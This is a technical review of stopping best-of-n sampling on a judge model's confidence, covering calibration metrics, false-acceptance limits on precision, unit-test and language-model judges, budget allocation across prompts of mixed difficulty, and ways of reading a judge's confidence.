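# Stopping Best-of-N Sampling on a Judge Model's Confidence

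## Best-of-n sampling, judge models and what calibration means

A language model draws each word fragment from a probability distribution, so it can answer the same question differently each time. Best-of-n sampling exploits this variation. One model, the generator, writes n candidate answers to the same prompt, a second model, the judge, scores them, and the system returns the candidate with the highest score. In the plain version, the developer fixes n in advance. Kalayci, Raman and Dughmi (2025) point out in *Optimal Stopping vs Best-Of-N for Inference Time Optimization* that this is wasteful, because some prompts yield a strong answer within a few draws and the system generates all n anyway. The natural remedy is to draw one candidate at a time and stop once the judge is confident that one is good. How well this works depends mostly on how reliable the judge's confidence is.

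### Coverage, and the problem of picking

Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Monkeys*, studied repeated sampling mainly by measuring coverage, the share of problems for which at least one sampled candidate is correct. On SWE-bench Lite, a collection of real issues from GitHub software projects, the model DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct solved 15.9% of the issues with one attempt per issue and 56% with 250. The best single-attempt system at the time solved 43%.

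If each independent draw solves a given problem with probability $p$, the chance that at least one of $n$ draws is correct is $1-(1-p)^n$. When problems differ in difficulty, putting their average success rate into this formula overstates coverage, the share of problems solved at least once. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) reports that Llama-3-8B-Instruct has an average success rate of 27% on problems from MATH, a set of competition problems. If all the problems were equally hard, ten draws would give 96% coverage. The measured rates for the individual problems give 61%, because the model almost never solves 44 of the 128. A stopping rule with a good judge uses most of its sampling budget on prompts like those 44.

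High coverage also helps only if the system can recognise a correct answer. The user gets one answer, so Iyengar writes the chance of success as the probability that a correct candidate exists times the probability that the system selects it given that it exists. When a program such as a proof checker or a thorough test suite can check every candidate, the second factor is close to 1. Elsewhere it can be far lower. On MATH, Brown and colleagues saw coverage rise from 82.9% with 100 samples to 98.44% with 10,000, while the best result from majority voting or a scoring model rose only from 40.50% to 41.41%.

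Newer models have the same problem on a smaller scale. Hu (2026), in *Oracle Gap and Signal Fidelity*, drew five candidates per problem from Qwen3.6-35B on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems. The first candidate was correct 72.3% of the time, and a perfect selector would have reached 84.1%. Selecting with the public tests that come with each problem reached 80.5%. A language model from the same family that read the five candidates and chose one reached 75.8%, about 30% of the available gain. In 199 cases it replaced a wrong first candidate with a correct one, and in 98 it did the reverse.

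Drawing more samples does not close the gap between coverage and the accuracy of the selected answer. In an experiment on formal geometry problems, *Diagnosing Sampled LLM Reasoning in Formal Geometry* (2026) reports a gap of 22.5 points at 8 samples and 30.9 points at 16. The explanation in *Inference-Time Amplification of Weak Reasoning Models* (2026) is that extra samples make a useful candidate more likely to appear but no easier to recognise.

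### Judges and reward models

The practice of having one language model assess the output of another got its usual name, "LLM-as-a-judge", from Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*. They describe two basic formats. In single-answer grading the judge reads one answer and gives it a score. In pairwise comparison it reads two and names the better one, or a tie. (In a third variant the judge also sees a reference solution, which is of little help here, since anyone who already holds the solution has no reason to sample.)

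The number of pairs grows with the square of the number of candidates, so comparing every pair among eight candidates takes 28 calls. Grading candidates individually takes fewer calls but can miss small differences. A stopping rule can use a grade after the first candidate but must wait for a second to use a comparison. Pairwise verdicts can also look more decisive than they are. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), the average grades that GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini gave to two sets of answers differed by only 0.19 and 0.36 points on a ten-point scale. Both models still picked winners when comparing the same answers in pairs, but on many questions the winner changed when the comparison was repeated.

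A reward model does a similar job but comes out of a different kind of training. It is a language model with an output layer that produces a single number, and its training data are pairs of answers in which one is marked as preferred. As *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains, the usual training objective treats the probability that answer $i$ beats answer $j$ as

$$P(i \succ j) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_i - r_j)}},$$

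where $r_i$ and $r_j$ are the two scores. Only the difference enters. Add 5 to every score and nothing changes, so a reward of 3.2 means nothing by itself. For picking the best of a fixed n this is harmless, because the order is all that counts. For stopping it is a real problem. Jacobson, Xie and Frazier (2026), in *Latency-Aware Adaptive Best-of-$N$*, note that raw rewards are not comparable across prompts, which means that one fixed cutoff may be trivial to reach on one prompt and out of reach on the next. Outcome reward models avoid this difficulty in principle. They learn from answers with the labels "correct" and "incorrect" and output a probability of correctness, and a threshold on a probability at least has a meaning.

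### The stopping loop and its cost

The basic procedure is short:

1. Draw a candidate from the generator.
2. Get the judge's confidence that it is correct (or good enough).
3. If the confidence passes the threshold, or the budget of n draws is spent, return the best candidate so far. Otherwise go back to step 1.

*Strategic Self-Consistency* (2026) states the rule as stopping once $\max_{i \le k} R(y_i) \ge r^*$, where $R$ is the score, $y_1,\dots,y_k$ are the candidates so far and $r^*$ is the target. *Inverse Reasoning Models for Efficient Post-Training and Verification from Answer-Only Data* (2026) states it as returning the first answer whose verifier probability exceeds a threshold ("verifier" is the common word for a judge whose verdict is just correct or incorrect). When candidates are drawn one at a time, these are the same rule, because the candidate that first raises the maximum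 to the target is always the newest one. The second paper also reports both accuracy and the expected number of draws over a range of thresholds, which is the right approach because either number alone is easy to make look good.

Write $c_g$ for the cost of generating a candidate, $c_j$ for the cost of judging it and $T$ for the number of draws the loop makes. If candidates cost roughly the same, the comparison is

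$$\mathbb{E}[T]\,(c_g + c_j) \quad\text{against}\quad n\,(c_g + c_j).$$

$T$ never exceeds $n$, so the loop never uses more compute than fixed best-of-n with the same judge. The compute spent on judging cancels in the ratio between the two, but not in a comparison with a single unjudged answer. Iyengar counts a call to a language model judge as one generation. By that count, a loop that averages two draws uses four times as much compute as one unjudged answer.

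If the judge accepts each draw on a given prompt with probability $s$, the expected number of draws is $(1-(1-s)^n)/s$. With $s = 0.5$ and $n = 8$, that is 2.0 instead of 8. As with coverage, averages can mislead, because using a pooled acceptance rate overstates the savings when acceptance varies across prompts. If the judge accepts 90% of draws on half the prompts and 5% on the other half, the easy half needs 1.1 draws on average and the hard half 6.7, for an overall mean of 3.9. Applying the formula to the average acceptance rate of 47.5% gives only 2.1.

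The formula leaves out waiting time and the risk of false acceptance. A server can generate n candidates in parallel, but the loop must wait for each verdict, and Jacobson and colleagues consider drawing one candidate at a time a poor choice when waiting time matters. The loop also ends at the first acceptance, even if the judge is wrong, so each additional draw on a hard prompt is another chance of a false acceptance.

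### What calibration means

A judge's confidence can be obtained in several ways, from asking it for a percentage to reading the probabilities it assigns to its output tokens. Each method produces a number between 0 and 1 that ideally behaves like a probability. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) gives the standard definition of calibration, which is that among all verdicts with confidence $p$, a share $p$ are correct.

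Expected calibration error (ECE) measures the departure from this. It sorts the verdicts into bins by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and actual accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps with each bin weighted by its size:

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_m \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr|.$$

Suppose a judge model gives 100 verdicts of "this candidate is correct". Sixty have a confidence of 0.95, and 48 of those are right. The other forty have a confidence of 0.65, and 26 of those are right. Accuracy is 0.80 in the first bin, a gap of 0.15, and 0.65 in the second, a gap of zero. The ECE is $0.6 \times 0.15 + 0.4 \times 0 = 0.09$. All of the error comes from the first bin, the one that triggers stopping, where the gap is larger than the ECE suggests. A developer who sets the threshold at 0.9 would expect one in twenty accepted answers to be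 wrong, but the actual rate is one in five.

The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the confidence and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 for a right verdict and 0 for a wrong one. Lower is better. AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that a randomly chosen right verdict has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing. AUROC measures discrimination, so it depends only on the ranking of the confidences, not their size. The table gives all three measures for the judge in the example, for the same judge after a correction that turns 0.95 into 0.80, and for a judge whose confidence is always the overall accuracy, 0.74.

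| Judge | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| As in the example | 0.09 | 0.201 | 0.59 |
| With 0.95 corrected to 0.80 | 0 | 0.187 | 0.59 |
| Always 0.74 | 0 | 0.192 | 0.50 |

The constant judge has a perfect ECE and a better Brier score than the original judge, but it is useless in a stopping loop because it gives every draw the same confidence. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense describe the same case with different numbers, in which a model always gives 0.7, is right 70% of the time, and is therefore perfectly calibrated. With such a judge, the loop stops after the first draw on every prompt if the threshold is 0.7 or below, and never stops early if the threshold is higher.

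Real models come close to this. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (Ghosh, Kumar and Garg, 2026) compared two signals on 842 questions that small Qwen2.5 models had answered: the confidence a model stated in its own answer, and the agreement among ten sampled answers. Neither signal comes from a separate judge, but the metrics work the same way. Stated confidence had the better ECE, 0.037 against 0.070, but the worse Brier score, 0.171 against 0.147, because it separated right answers from wrong ones only half as well. Its ECE was low because it stayed near the average accuracy. In nine of the ten combinations of model and task, the stated confidence, after a calibration step, never rose above 0.50, so a loop with a threshold of 0.6 would have used its whole budget on every question.

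Much stronger models can show the opposite failure, with fairly good ranking but poor calibration. In *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026), GPT-5.6-sol and Claude Opus 5 estimated how likely scientific hypotheses were given the evidence. They ranked supported hypotheses above unsupported ones with AUROCs of 0.737 and 0.752, but their Brier scores were not significantly better than those of a forecaster who always gives the base rate, and their estimates were systematically too low. This failure is easier to fix than poor discrimination, because a simple rescaling fitted on labelled examples can repair the calibration while leaving the ranking unchanged. A developer with enough labelled examples from the task could skip the rescaling and tune the threshold directly. Calibration is more useful when the threshold has to match the actual probability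 of being correct on prompts that nobody has labelled.

### Three different questions

The judge's confidence can mean at least three things, and papers on stopping do not always make clear which one they measure.

ECE, Brier score and AUROC, computed over a pool of prompts, measure how well a judge's confidence predicts whether an answer is correct, but a judge can do well on them without reading the answer. *Calibration Is Not Enough* (Xia, Ulmer and colleagues, 2026) simulated 100,000 questions of varying difficulty, with ten answers each, and a confidence estimator that uses the difficulty of each question but ignores the content of the answer. The estimator reached an ECE of 0.01, a Brier score of 0.17 and an AUROC of 0.83. In the stopping loop, such an estimator gives every candidate for a prompt the same score, so the loop either accepts the first candidate or rejects them all, and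 the scores can't be used to choose among the rejected candidates.

Choosing a candidate requires knowing whether it is better than the others for the same prompt. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, argues that best-of-n depends on the relative order within a prompt and not on absolute calibration. A judge that gives 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 to candidates whose true chances of being correct are 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8 always picks the best one, but its scores never reach a stopping threshold of 0.75. Some of a judge's apparent skill usually comes from telling easy prompts from hard ones. This effect was mild for a verifier on SWE-Bench Verified, a set of software tasks, where Iyengar found an AUROC of 0.79 over the pooled candidates and 0.75 within tasks.

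The remaining question is whether another draw would be better, which depends on the generator as well as the current candidate. Suppose the judge gives the best candidate so far a confidence of 0.3 on each of two prompts. The generator is right in half its attempts on the first prompt and in one of 200 on the second. Another draw is probably worthwhile on the first and almost certainly not on the second, though the judge's confidence is the same. Jacobson and colleagues convert a reward into the probability that a fresh draw from the same generator would score lower. In *Adaptive Inference-Time Compute* (2024), the generator itself predicts the chance that starting over will give a better response. For an essay or a piece of advice, where "correct" has no sharp meaning, this may be the only one of the three questions that bears on when to stop. However, a low chance of improvement doesn't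 mean the current answer is correct. If the generator always gets a prompt wrong, the best of eight answers may well be better than a ninth would be, and a rule based on this probability would sensibly stop there and return a wrong answer.

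## Accepting the first candidate the judge approves

In the simplest stopping loop, the judge answers yes or no to each candidate, and the first yes ends the loop. A confidence above the threshold counts as a yes. Three numbers determine how long the loop runs and how often it returns a correct answer.

### The ceiling on precision

Take a single prompt. The generator answers it correctly with probability $p$. The judge accepts a correct candidate with probability $t$, its true-positive rate, and a wrong one with probability $f$, its false-positive rate. A draw can pass either way, so the acceptance rate is

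$$a = pt + (1-p)f.$$

If the draws are independent, the loop needs $1/a$ of them on average. It returns a correct answer on draw $k$ when the judge has rejected the first $k-1$ candidates and the next one is both correct and accepted. Adding up the probabilities of this over all $k$ gives

$$\sum_{k=1}^{\infty}(1-a)^{k-1}\,pt = \frac{pt}{a}.$$

That is also the judge's precision on a single draw, the share of accepted candidates that are correct. Extra draws raise the chance that the loop accepts something, but not the chance that the accepted answer is correct.

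With a cap of $n$ draws, the chance of returning a correct answer is $\frac{pt}{a}\bigl(1-(1-a)^n\bigr)$. Iyengar derives this formula and proves that a system does equally well if it draws all $n$ candidates and picks one of the accepted ones at random. Having several accepted candidates helps only if the judge can also rank them, for example by scoring them so that the system can choose the highest.

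The precision formula is easier to read as odds:

$$\frac{\text{correct}}{\text{wrong}}\ \text{among accepted} = \frac{p}{1-p}\cdot\frac{t}{f}.$$

With $t = 0.9$ and $f = 0.1$, a yes from the judge multiplies the odds that an answer is correct by nine. On a prompt the generator gets right 80% of the time, the odds go from 4 to 36, and 97% of accepted answers are correct. On a prompt it gets right 5% of the time, they go from 1 in 19 to 9 in 19, and only 32% are correct. Even with a much stricter judge, more than half of the accepted answers can be wrong if the generator is rarely right. *Compute-Bounded Security Assurance* (2026) gives an example in which 1% of proposals are correct, $t$ is 0.9 and $f$ is only 0.01, and 48% of the accepted proposals are correct. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) derives the same relationship for solutions collected as training data, where a weaker generator produces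 a larger share of verified solutions that are wrong.

Asking the judge again about the same candidate, by contrast, can change $t$ and $f$. *Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI* (2026) treats repeated checks of one answer as a way to strengthen the verdict, and fresh answers as only search. Rautenberg and Schippkus (2026), in *Probabilistic Guarantees for Reducing Contextual Hallucinations in LLMs*, use the same acceptance formula and show that a majority vote over repeated judge calls makes wrong selections exponentially rarer. Their experiments match the theory, but they simulate the judge with a program that flips the true label a quarter of the time, independently on each call. Real judges tend to make the same mistakes. In data that Iyengar analysed, a third of the 11,015 wrong answers to problems from MATH-500, a subset of MATH, were each accepted by at least six of eight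 language model judges.

### Easy and hard prompts in one batch

The ceiling applies to each prompt separately, and a real workload mixes prompts with very different ceilings. Suppose half the prompts have $p = 0.8$ and half have $p = 0.05$, and the judge has $t = 0.9$ and $f = 0.1$ on all of them. The acceptance rate is 0.74 on the easy prompts and 0.14 on the hard ones. The table compares three caps on the number of draws. If the judge accepts nothing within the cap, the system gives no answer.

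| Cap on draws | Correct answers per 100 prompts | Wrong answers per 100 prompts | Precision of acceptance | Mean draws per prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 38 | 6 | 87% | 1.0 |
| 4 | 56 | 17 | 77% | 2.3 |
| None | 65 | 35 | 65% | 4.2 |

With one draw per prompt, most of the accepted answers are to easy prompts, because the judge rejects most answers to the hard ones. Without a cap, every prompt ends with an accepted answer, so half of the accepted answers are to hard prompts. The loop retries each hard prompt about seven times on average, and two times out of three it ends by accepting a wrong answer. Removing a cap of four draws adds about 9 correct answers and 19 wrong ones per 100 prompts.

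Of the answers accepted on the first draw, 87% are correct. This falls to 72% on the second draw, 53% on the third and 40% on the fourth. The judge is exactly as good on the fourth draw as on the first, but by then 97% of the prompts still being sampled are hard.

Judges are usually calibrated on one answer per prompt, and that calibration does not carry over to the stopped loop. A judge that attached a confidence of 0.87 to every yes would look perfectly calibrated on its acceptances in the single-answer test, but in the uncapped loop only 65% of the answers it accepts are correct. Calibration would carry over if it held at each level of difficulty, with a confidence of 0.97 on the easy prompts and 0.32 on the hard ones, because the judge's precision on any one prompt doesn't depend on the number of draws. A developer whose judge isn't calibrated this way could at least lower the confidence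 after each rejection, since a rejection is evidence that the prompt is hard.

The same effect complicates "verifier gain", a useful measure from *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025). The paper defines it as the precision of acceptance over a whole dataset minus the generator's plain accuracy, and presents it as the limit that the improvement from resampling approaches. In the example above, the generator's accuracy is 42.5%, so the verifier gain is 44 points, but the uncapped loop gains only 22. Lu and colleagues also ran the loop for 144 pairs of generator and judge, with up to ten attempts per problem, and verifier gain correlated strongly with the measured improvement. This correlation supports using verifier gain to compare pairs of models, but it is much weaker evidence of how large the improvement will be on a workload of mixed difficulty.

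### Unit tests as the judge

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, argued early on that false acceptances limit how much repeated sampling can improve results. At the time, some hoped that a weak, cheap model could match a strong one if it was sampled enough times.

They tested this on HumanEval and MBPP, two collections of short programming tasks. Each task comes with a few unit tests, and extended versions of both collections add many more. The original tests served as the judge, and the extended tests were used to check whether a program was actually correct. In one HumanEval task, for example, the function must return the positive numbers in a list. A program by the model CodeGen-6B also converted the numbers to integers, which is wrong, but it passed the original tests because they contained only integers. For most models they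 had at least 200 programs per HumanEval task, and they had at least 50 per MBPP task.

Weaker models had a larger share of wrong programs among those accepted. For several models, accepted programs were correct less often than a single unchecked program from GPT-4o. These models can't match GPT-4o by resampling, even with unlimited samples. Tasks with poor tests accounted for much of the effect.

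A second experiment measured how many attempts are best when a wrong answer does harm. A correct accepted program earned 1 point, a wrong one lost between 0 and 8 points, and a task with no accepted program scored 0. Stroebl and colleagues replayed 200 stored programs per task in 1,000 random orders and counted the points for every cap on attempts up to 200. Computation carried no penalty, so only false acceptances could make a higher cap worse. The best cap was still often below 10. When a wrong program lost four times as many points as a correct one earned, the best cap was 5 or less for all four Llama-3.1 and Code Llama models in the comparison. At high enough penalties, the best choice was to make no attempts.

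The two-group example shows why. If a wrong answer does $c$ times as much harm as a correct one does good, another draw is worthwhile only while the precision of acceptance on that draw is above $c/(1+c)$. For $c = 1$ the threshold is 50%, so the third draw (53%) is worthwhile but the fourth (40%) is not. For $c = 4$ the threshold is 80%, and only the first draw exceeds it. For $c = 8$ it is 89%, so even the first draw, at 87%, does more harm than good. Stroebl and colleagues explain their result with a similar model of easy and hard tasks. When fitted to Llama-3.1-8B on HumanEval, their model has a false-positive rate of 0.25, and the best cap is three draws or fewer.

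The share of wrong programs among the accepted ones rose steeply with the number of attempts for Llama-3.1-70B but only gradually for Code Llama and Cohere's Command models, which could therefore use many more attempts when errors did little harm. Stroebl and colleagues found no intuitive reason for the different rates.

Their "false positive rate" is easy to confuse with $f$. It is the share of accepted answers that are wrong, and it falls as models get better, whereas $f$, the share of wrong answers that pass, rises. Iyengar measured $f$ on the same HumanEval data and found that it rose from 1.5% for Vicuna-7B to 31% for GPT-4o, with a rank correlation of 0.97 between $f$ and accuracy across 17 models. A strong model's mistakes are probably near misses that simple tests don't catch. Both findings can be true. If every correct program passes, a generator that is right 10% of the time with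 $f = 0.015$ has a precision of 88%, and one that is right 90% of the time with $f = 0.31$ has a precision of 97%.

A developer who upgrades the generator therefore has to measure $f$ again. Part of the problem is easy to fix if the judge gives scores, because the developer can adjust the passing threshold, which isn't possible with pass-or-fail tests. Iyengar compared wrong answers from Llama models with 70 billion and 8 billion parameters. At a fixed threshold, 16 of 19 reward models passed the larger model's wrong answers more often than the smaller model's. With a separate threshold for each generator, set so that 90% of its correct answers passed, only 9 of the 19 did.

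### Language models as the judge

Language model judges can be far more lenient than unit tests. In the MATH-500 data with eight judges, a randomly chosen judge accepted 93% of correct answers and 51% of wrong ones. Acceptance by such a judge multiplies the odds that an answer is correct by only 1.8, compared with nine in the example. The average ceiling per problem was 0.72, so a loop that runs until the judge accepts an answer would be wrong on more than a quarter of the problems.

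The rate depends on which model judges which. Lu and colleagues evaluated 37 models on nine benchmarks and found that gains were smallest when a model judged its own answers and largest when the judge came from a different model family. The more a judge's own solutions resembled the generator's, the more wrong answers it accepted. Training models to reason made this worse when the judge and generator were from the same family and better when they were from different families. Gains were also larger on mathematics and logic puzzles such as Sudoku than on questions of general or scientific knowledge, where checking an answer takes much the same knowledge as producing it.

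The two-group example assumes that $t$ and $f$ are the same on every prompt. They generally vary, and how they vary affects the loop's accuracy. If $f$ still averages 0.1 but is 0.15 on the easy prompts and 0.05 on the hard ones, the uncapped loop is right 72% of the time instead of 65%. If $f$ is 0.05 on the easy prompts and 0.15 on the hard ones, it is right 61% of the time. The averages of $t$ and $f$ over the whole dataset are the same in all three cases, so we can't use them to distinguish these judges.

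Iyengar found the same problem in real data. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, both of the judges' acceptance rates varied with question difficulty (rank correlations of 0.54 for $t$ and 0.65 for $f$). A forecast from pooled rates predicted that making nine judge calls per candidate instead of one would add 7.3 points of accuracy at 16 candidates per question. The real gain was 3.3 points, which matched a forecast that kept each calibration question together with its own judge rates. On software tasks, where the judge was more lenient on easy issues, letting its rates vary by issue roughly halved the forecasting error.

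### Planning the loop from a labelled pilot

Iyengar's planner, SPLIT, uses the success formula to decide how to allocate a fixed budget. The developer first collects a pilot sample, typically 8 to 64 candidates per task, with the judge's verdicts and labels showing which candidates are correct. SPLIT uses this sample to estimate how difficulty varies across tasks, how often the judge errs, and how often different generators fail on the same tasks. It then predicts the success rate of every available combination of generators, number of candidates, number of judge calls and acceptance threshold, and picks the best one within the budget.

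The tests used stored answers to mathematics, science and programming problems and measured success on tasks outside the pilot. In every setting, some version of SPLIT came within 0.8 percentage points of the combination that turned out best, and the smallest gap was within 0.02 points. Each fixed rule in the comparison, such as always using the strongest model or always using nine judges, lost at least 2.5 points in at least one setting.

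A fixed threshold was among the rules that failed. On SWE-Bench Verified, a software agent resolved 32.5% of the issues when it submitted its first patch unchecked. It resolved only 25.1% when it submitted that patch only if the judge scored it at least 0.5, because the judge rejected correct patches and the agent had no second attempt. SPLIT skipped the judge with one attempt, used a lenient threshold with two, and became stricter from four onwards. This makes sense if an unanswered task counts as a failure, as it did here. An application in which a wrong patch is worse than none would need a stricter threshold from the start.

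On the same data, the version of SPLIT with pooled judge rates lost 2.36 points relative to the best choice in hindsight, almost as much as the fixed threshold did. The version with rates that varied by issue lost 0.33 points.

Iyengar also measured the savings from stopping at the first acceptance. On CodeContests, a set of competition programming problems, with public tests as the judge, the loop used 5% to 25% less of the budget than drawing every planned candidate, with almost the same success rate. At the largest budget, it solved 15.2% of the problems instead of 15.3% and used three quarters as much of the budget. Moving the savings to unresolved problems raised the success rate by about half a percentage point on average. The gains are small mainly because most of these problems are never solved by any generator, so the loop seldom stops early.

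The paper also gives a bound that helps in choosing a cap. With $n$ draws per prompt, false acceptances lower the success rate by at most $n$ times the average $f$, compared with a judge that makes no false acceptances but rejects as many correct answers. At $f = 0.01$ and four draws, the loss is at most 4 percentage points, and the developer can mostly ignore false acceptances. At $f = 0.5$ the bound is useless because it reaches 100 percentage points with only two draws.

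All of this assumes that the pilot resembles the real workload. When the pilot consisted of older, weaker systems, every forecasting method in the comparison badly underestimated how well newer systems would do. The formula also assumes that candidates for the same prompt are independent, so it fails when a generator keeps producing the same wrong answer.

### Giving up on hard prompts

In the two-group example, 84% of the draws go to the hard prompts when there is no cap. If the developer knew which prompts were hard and skipped them, the loop would return 49 correct answers and 1 wrong one per 100 prompts, using a third as many draws as the four-draw cap. Compared with taking a single draw on every prompt, that is more correct answers, fewer wrong ones and fewer draws.

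*Give Up to Get More* (Bae, 2026) studies how to divide a shared budget of attempts among many problems. If each attempt at a problem succeeds with probability $p$, adding one attempt to the $k$ already planned raises the chance of solving it by $p(1-p)^k$. This gain is greatest at $p = 1/(k+1)$ and falls towards zero for problems that are much harder or much easier. The best plan therefore gives the most attempts to problems of middling difficulty and few or none to hopeless ones. In a survey of 221 papers on dividing compute among prompts, Bae found at least 13 that give the most attempts to the hardest prompts, including one that samples until a response reaches a confidence threshold. Such rules are close to optimal when the model solves most of the problems, but on hard workloads the best of them achieved at most 13% of the possible gain.

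With a judge, the system can attempt problems one at a time and drop each one once the judge accepts an answer. The obvious policy is to cycle through the remaining problems. Bae compared this with Thompson sampling, which draws a plausible success rate for each problem from the current estimate and attempts the problem with the highest draw. The starting estimates came from a related model's past results on the same problems. On MATH, with the small model Pythia-1.4B and an average of 16 attempts per problem, Thompson sampling raised the share of solved problems from 14% to 27%. Nearly all of the gain came from knowing which problems were solvable, since without the past results, neither Thompson sampling nor the study's two other policies beat cycling by more than 0.3 points.

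Judge errors matter most here, and the experiments with a perfect judge leave them out, so Bae then added them. Rejecting 20% of correct answers made little difference, but accepting wrong answers was much more harmful. For Pythia-1.4B, the gain in these runs was 11.1 points with no errors, 10.1 when the judge accepted 1% of wrong answers, 6.7 at 2% and 0.6 at 5%. The gain shrinks because a problem leaves the pool once the judge accepts an answer, whether or not the answer is right. At a false-positive rate of 5%, a hopeless problem has a 56% chance of leaving within 16 attempts. Taking turns then also abandons the hopeless problems, though with wrong answers, so a smarter policy has little left to improve on.

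Real reward models did far worse than these simulated judges. Bae took GPQA questions that Llama-3.1-8B answers correctly less than 30% of the time, and allowed an average of two attempts per question. With a perfect judge, 23% of the questions ended with a correct answer. With the reward model ArmorRM, its threshold set to accept 5% of wrong answers, 1.0% ended with a correct answer and 7.8% with a wrong one. Most of the reward models could hardly distinguish right answers from wrong ones on these questions, so a threshold strict enough to exclude the wrong answers also excluded nearly all the right ones. A process reward model, which scores each step of a solution, did better on hard MATH-500 problems, but its results were still 7.2% wrong answers and 12.6% correct ones.

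The gains also depend on having records for the same problems, which are available when a test suite is rerun for each new model but not when a user asks a new question. As a substitute, Bae asked strong language models to judge the difficulty of the MATH problems from their text. These estimates correlated well with the success of large models but poorly with that of the weak Pythia models (rank correlations of 0.36 to 0.40), and they improved the results by at most 1.7 points.

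### Predicting difficulty before judging

*Easier to Judge than to Find* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) introduces DiSP, a system whose candidates are sets of worked examples to place in the prompt, rather than answers. A language model classifies text more accurately with some examples than with others, but finding the best set takes a lot of computation. DiSP first estimates the difficulty of a new query and sets the number of draws accordingly. It then draws random sets, uses a small judge model to predict whether the main model would answer correctly with each one, and uses the first set that the judge accepts.

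During training, the main model answered each query with many random sets of examples, and its success rate determined which of four difficulty levels the query belonged to. A small classifier then learned to predict the level from the query alone. Each of the three easier levels has its own judge, threshold and maximum number of draws, with larger judges for harder queries. If the judge accepts nothing within that maximum, DiSP attaches a warning. At the hardest level, DiSP skips judging, answers once with a random set and marks the query as hard.

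On five text classification tasks, average accuracy with Llama-3-8B was 77.6%, compared with 73.3% for one random set and 74.8% for the best competing method. With Qwen2.5-7B it was 82.9%, compared with 77.8% and 80.5%. The judge usually accepted one of the first two sets on easier queries. Rejecting a set takes very little compute here, because the main model answers only once, after the judge has accepted a set. A loop that judges finished answers has to generate every rejected answer in full.

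Wang and colleagues pay more attention to the judge's precision than to how many good sets it misses, which is sensible when another draw takes so little compute. They also prove that if the judge's score is within some margin of the true probability of success for every pair of query and examples, accepted sets succeed with a probability of at least the threshold minus that margin. This condition is much stronger than calibration on average, and it is essentially what the judge in the two-group example lacks.

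DiSP warned about 2.2% of queries, and 88% of those belonged to the hardest level. But that level made up 4% to 41% of all queries, depending on the task and the model, so DiSP gave no warning for most of the queries it was unlikely to get right.

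## Reading confidence from a language model judge

Unlike unit tests, which return only pass or fail, a language model judge can also return a degree of confidence. Because the judge's output is text, the developer has to choose where to read that confidence. The common choices are a number in the judge's written output, the probability of its verdict token, the share of repeated verdicts that agree, and the output of a small "probe" that takes the judge's internal activations as input. The stopping loop uses the probability that the candidate is correct, so a confidence of 0.9 in the verdict "incorrect" counts as 0.1.

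### Asking for a number

The simplest method is to add a line to the judge's prompt asking for a confidence from 0 to 100. This works with any model that returns text and uses a few extra tokens.

Models tend to state confidence near the top of the scale. *Screen Before You Interpret* (2026) tested models' confidence in their own answers and found that the median model stated 90 or more on 91% of the questions in one collection and 93% in another. A threshold of 50 would have accepted almost every answer. For most models, only a threshold between 90 and 95 separated the answers into useful groups.

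The stated confidence also depends on the wording of the prompt. Hsiao (2026), in *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge*, tested ten models on AggreFact, where the judge decides whether a source supports a text. One prompt asked for a verdict and a confidence. Another also warned the judge that it had been overconfident in the past and told it to argue both sides before deciding. With the second prompt, calibration error fell for every model, from 9.1% to 3.3% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 12.7% to 9.1% for GPT-5.4. The warning alone accounted for nearly all of the improvement. Since a one-sentence warning can shift the stated confidence by several points, it is not a stable readout of something inside the model.

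In the older models, better calibration came with lower accuracy. GPT-4.1's balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on supported and unsupported texts) fell from 81.7% to 79.3%, while most of the newer models gained slightly. With the plain prompt, the newer models were not better calibrated than the older ones. GPT-5.4's calibration error was 12.7%, compared with 8.0% for GPT-4o.

### The probability of the verdict token

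Before a model writes each token, it computes a probability for every token it could write next. If the judge has to answer yes or no, the developer can read these probabilities at the point where the verdict appears. The usual measure, as *Auditing the Judge* (2026) defines it, is the share that "yes" has in the combined probability of the two verdicts:

$$p(\text{yes}) = \frac{q_{\text{yes}}}{q_{\text{yes}} + q_{\text{no}}},$$

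where $q_{\text{yes}}$ is the total probability of all the tokens that spell "yes" in some form, and $q_{\text{no}}$ is the same total for "no". If "yes" has probability 0.70, "Yes" 0.06 and "no" 0.19, the confidence is $0.76/0.95 = 0.80$. The printed verdict would be a bare "yes".

Reading confidence from token probabilities costs nothing beyond the judge call itself, but it needs an API that returns them. Hsiao found that access is shrinking. Anthropic's Claude models have never returned token probabilities, Google withdrew them with Gemini 3.0 Pro, and OpenAI returns them for GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 only in some configurations. *VERDI* (Qi, Dantsev and Sun, 2026) reports that the developer has to turn reasoning off to get them from GPT-5.4.

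A more basic problem arises when the judge writes out an analysis before its verdict. The verdict token then depends on that analysis, and its probability mostly reflects how clearly the analysis points one way. If $x$ is the prompt with the candidate and $r$ is an analysis, the quantity of interest is an average over all the analyses the judge might have written:

$$P(\text{yes} \mid x) = \sum_r P(r \mid x)\,P(\text{yes} \mid x, r).$$

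A single run shows only one of the terms $P(\text{yes} \mid x, r)$. Suppose the judge writes a favourable analysis in seven runs out of ten and an unfavourable one in the rest, and each time gives the matching verdict a probability of 0.999. The developer sees near-certainty in every run, even though the verdict is yes in only about seven out of ten.

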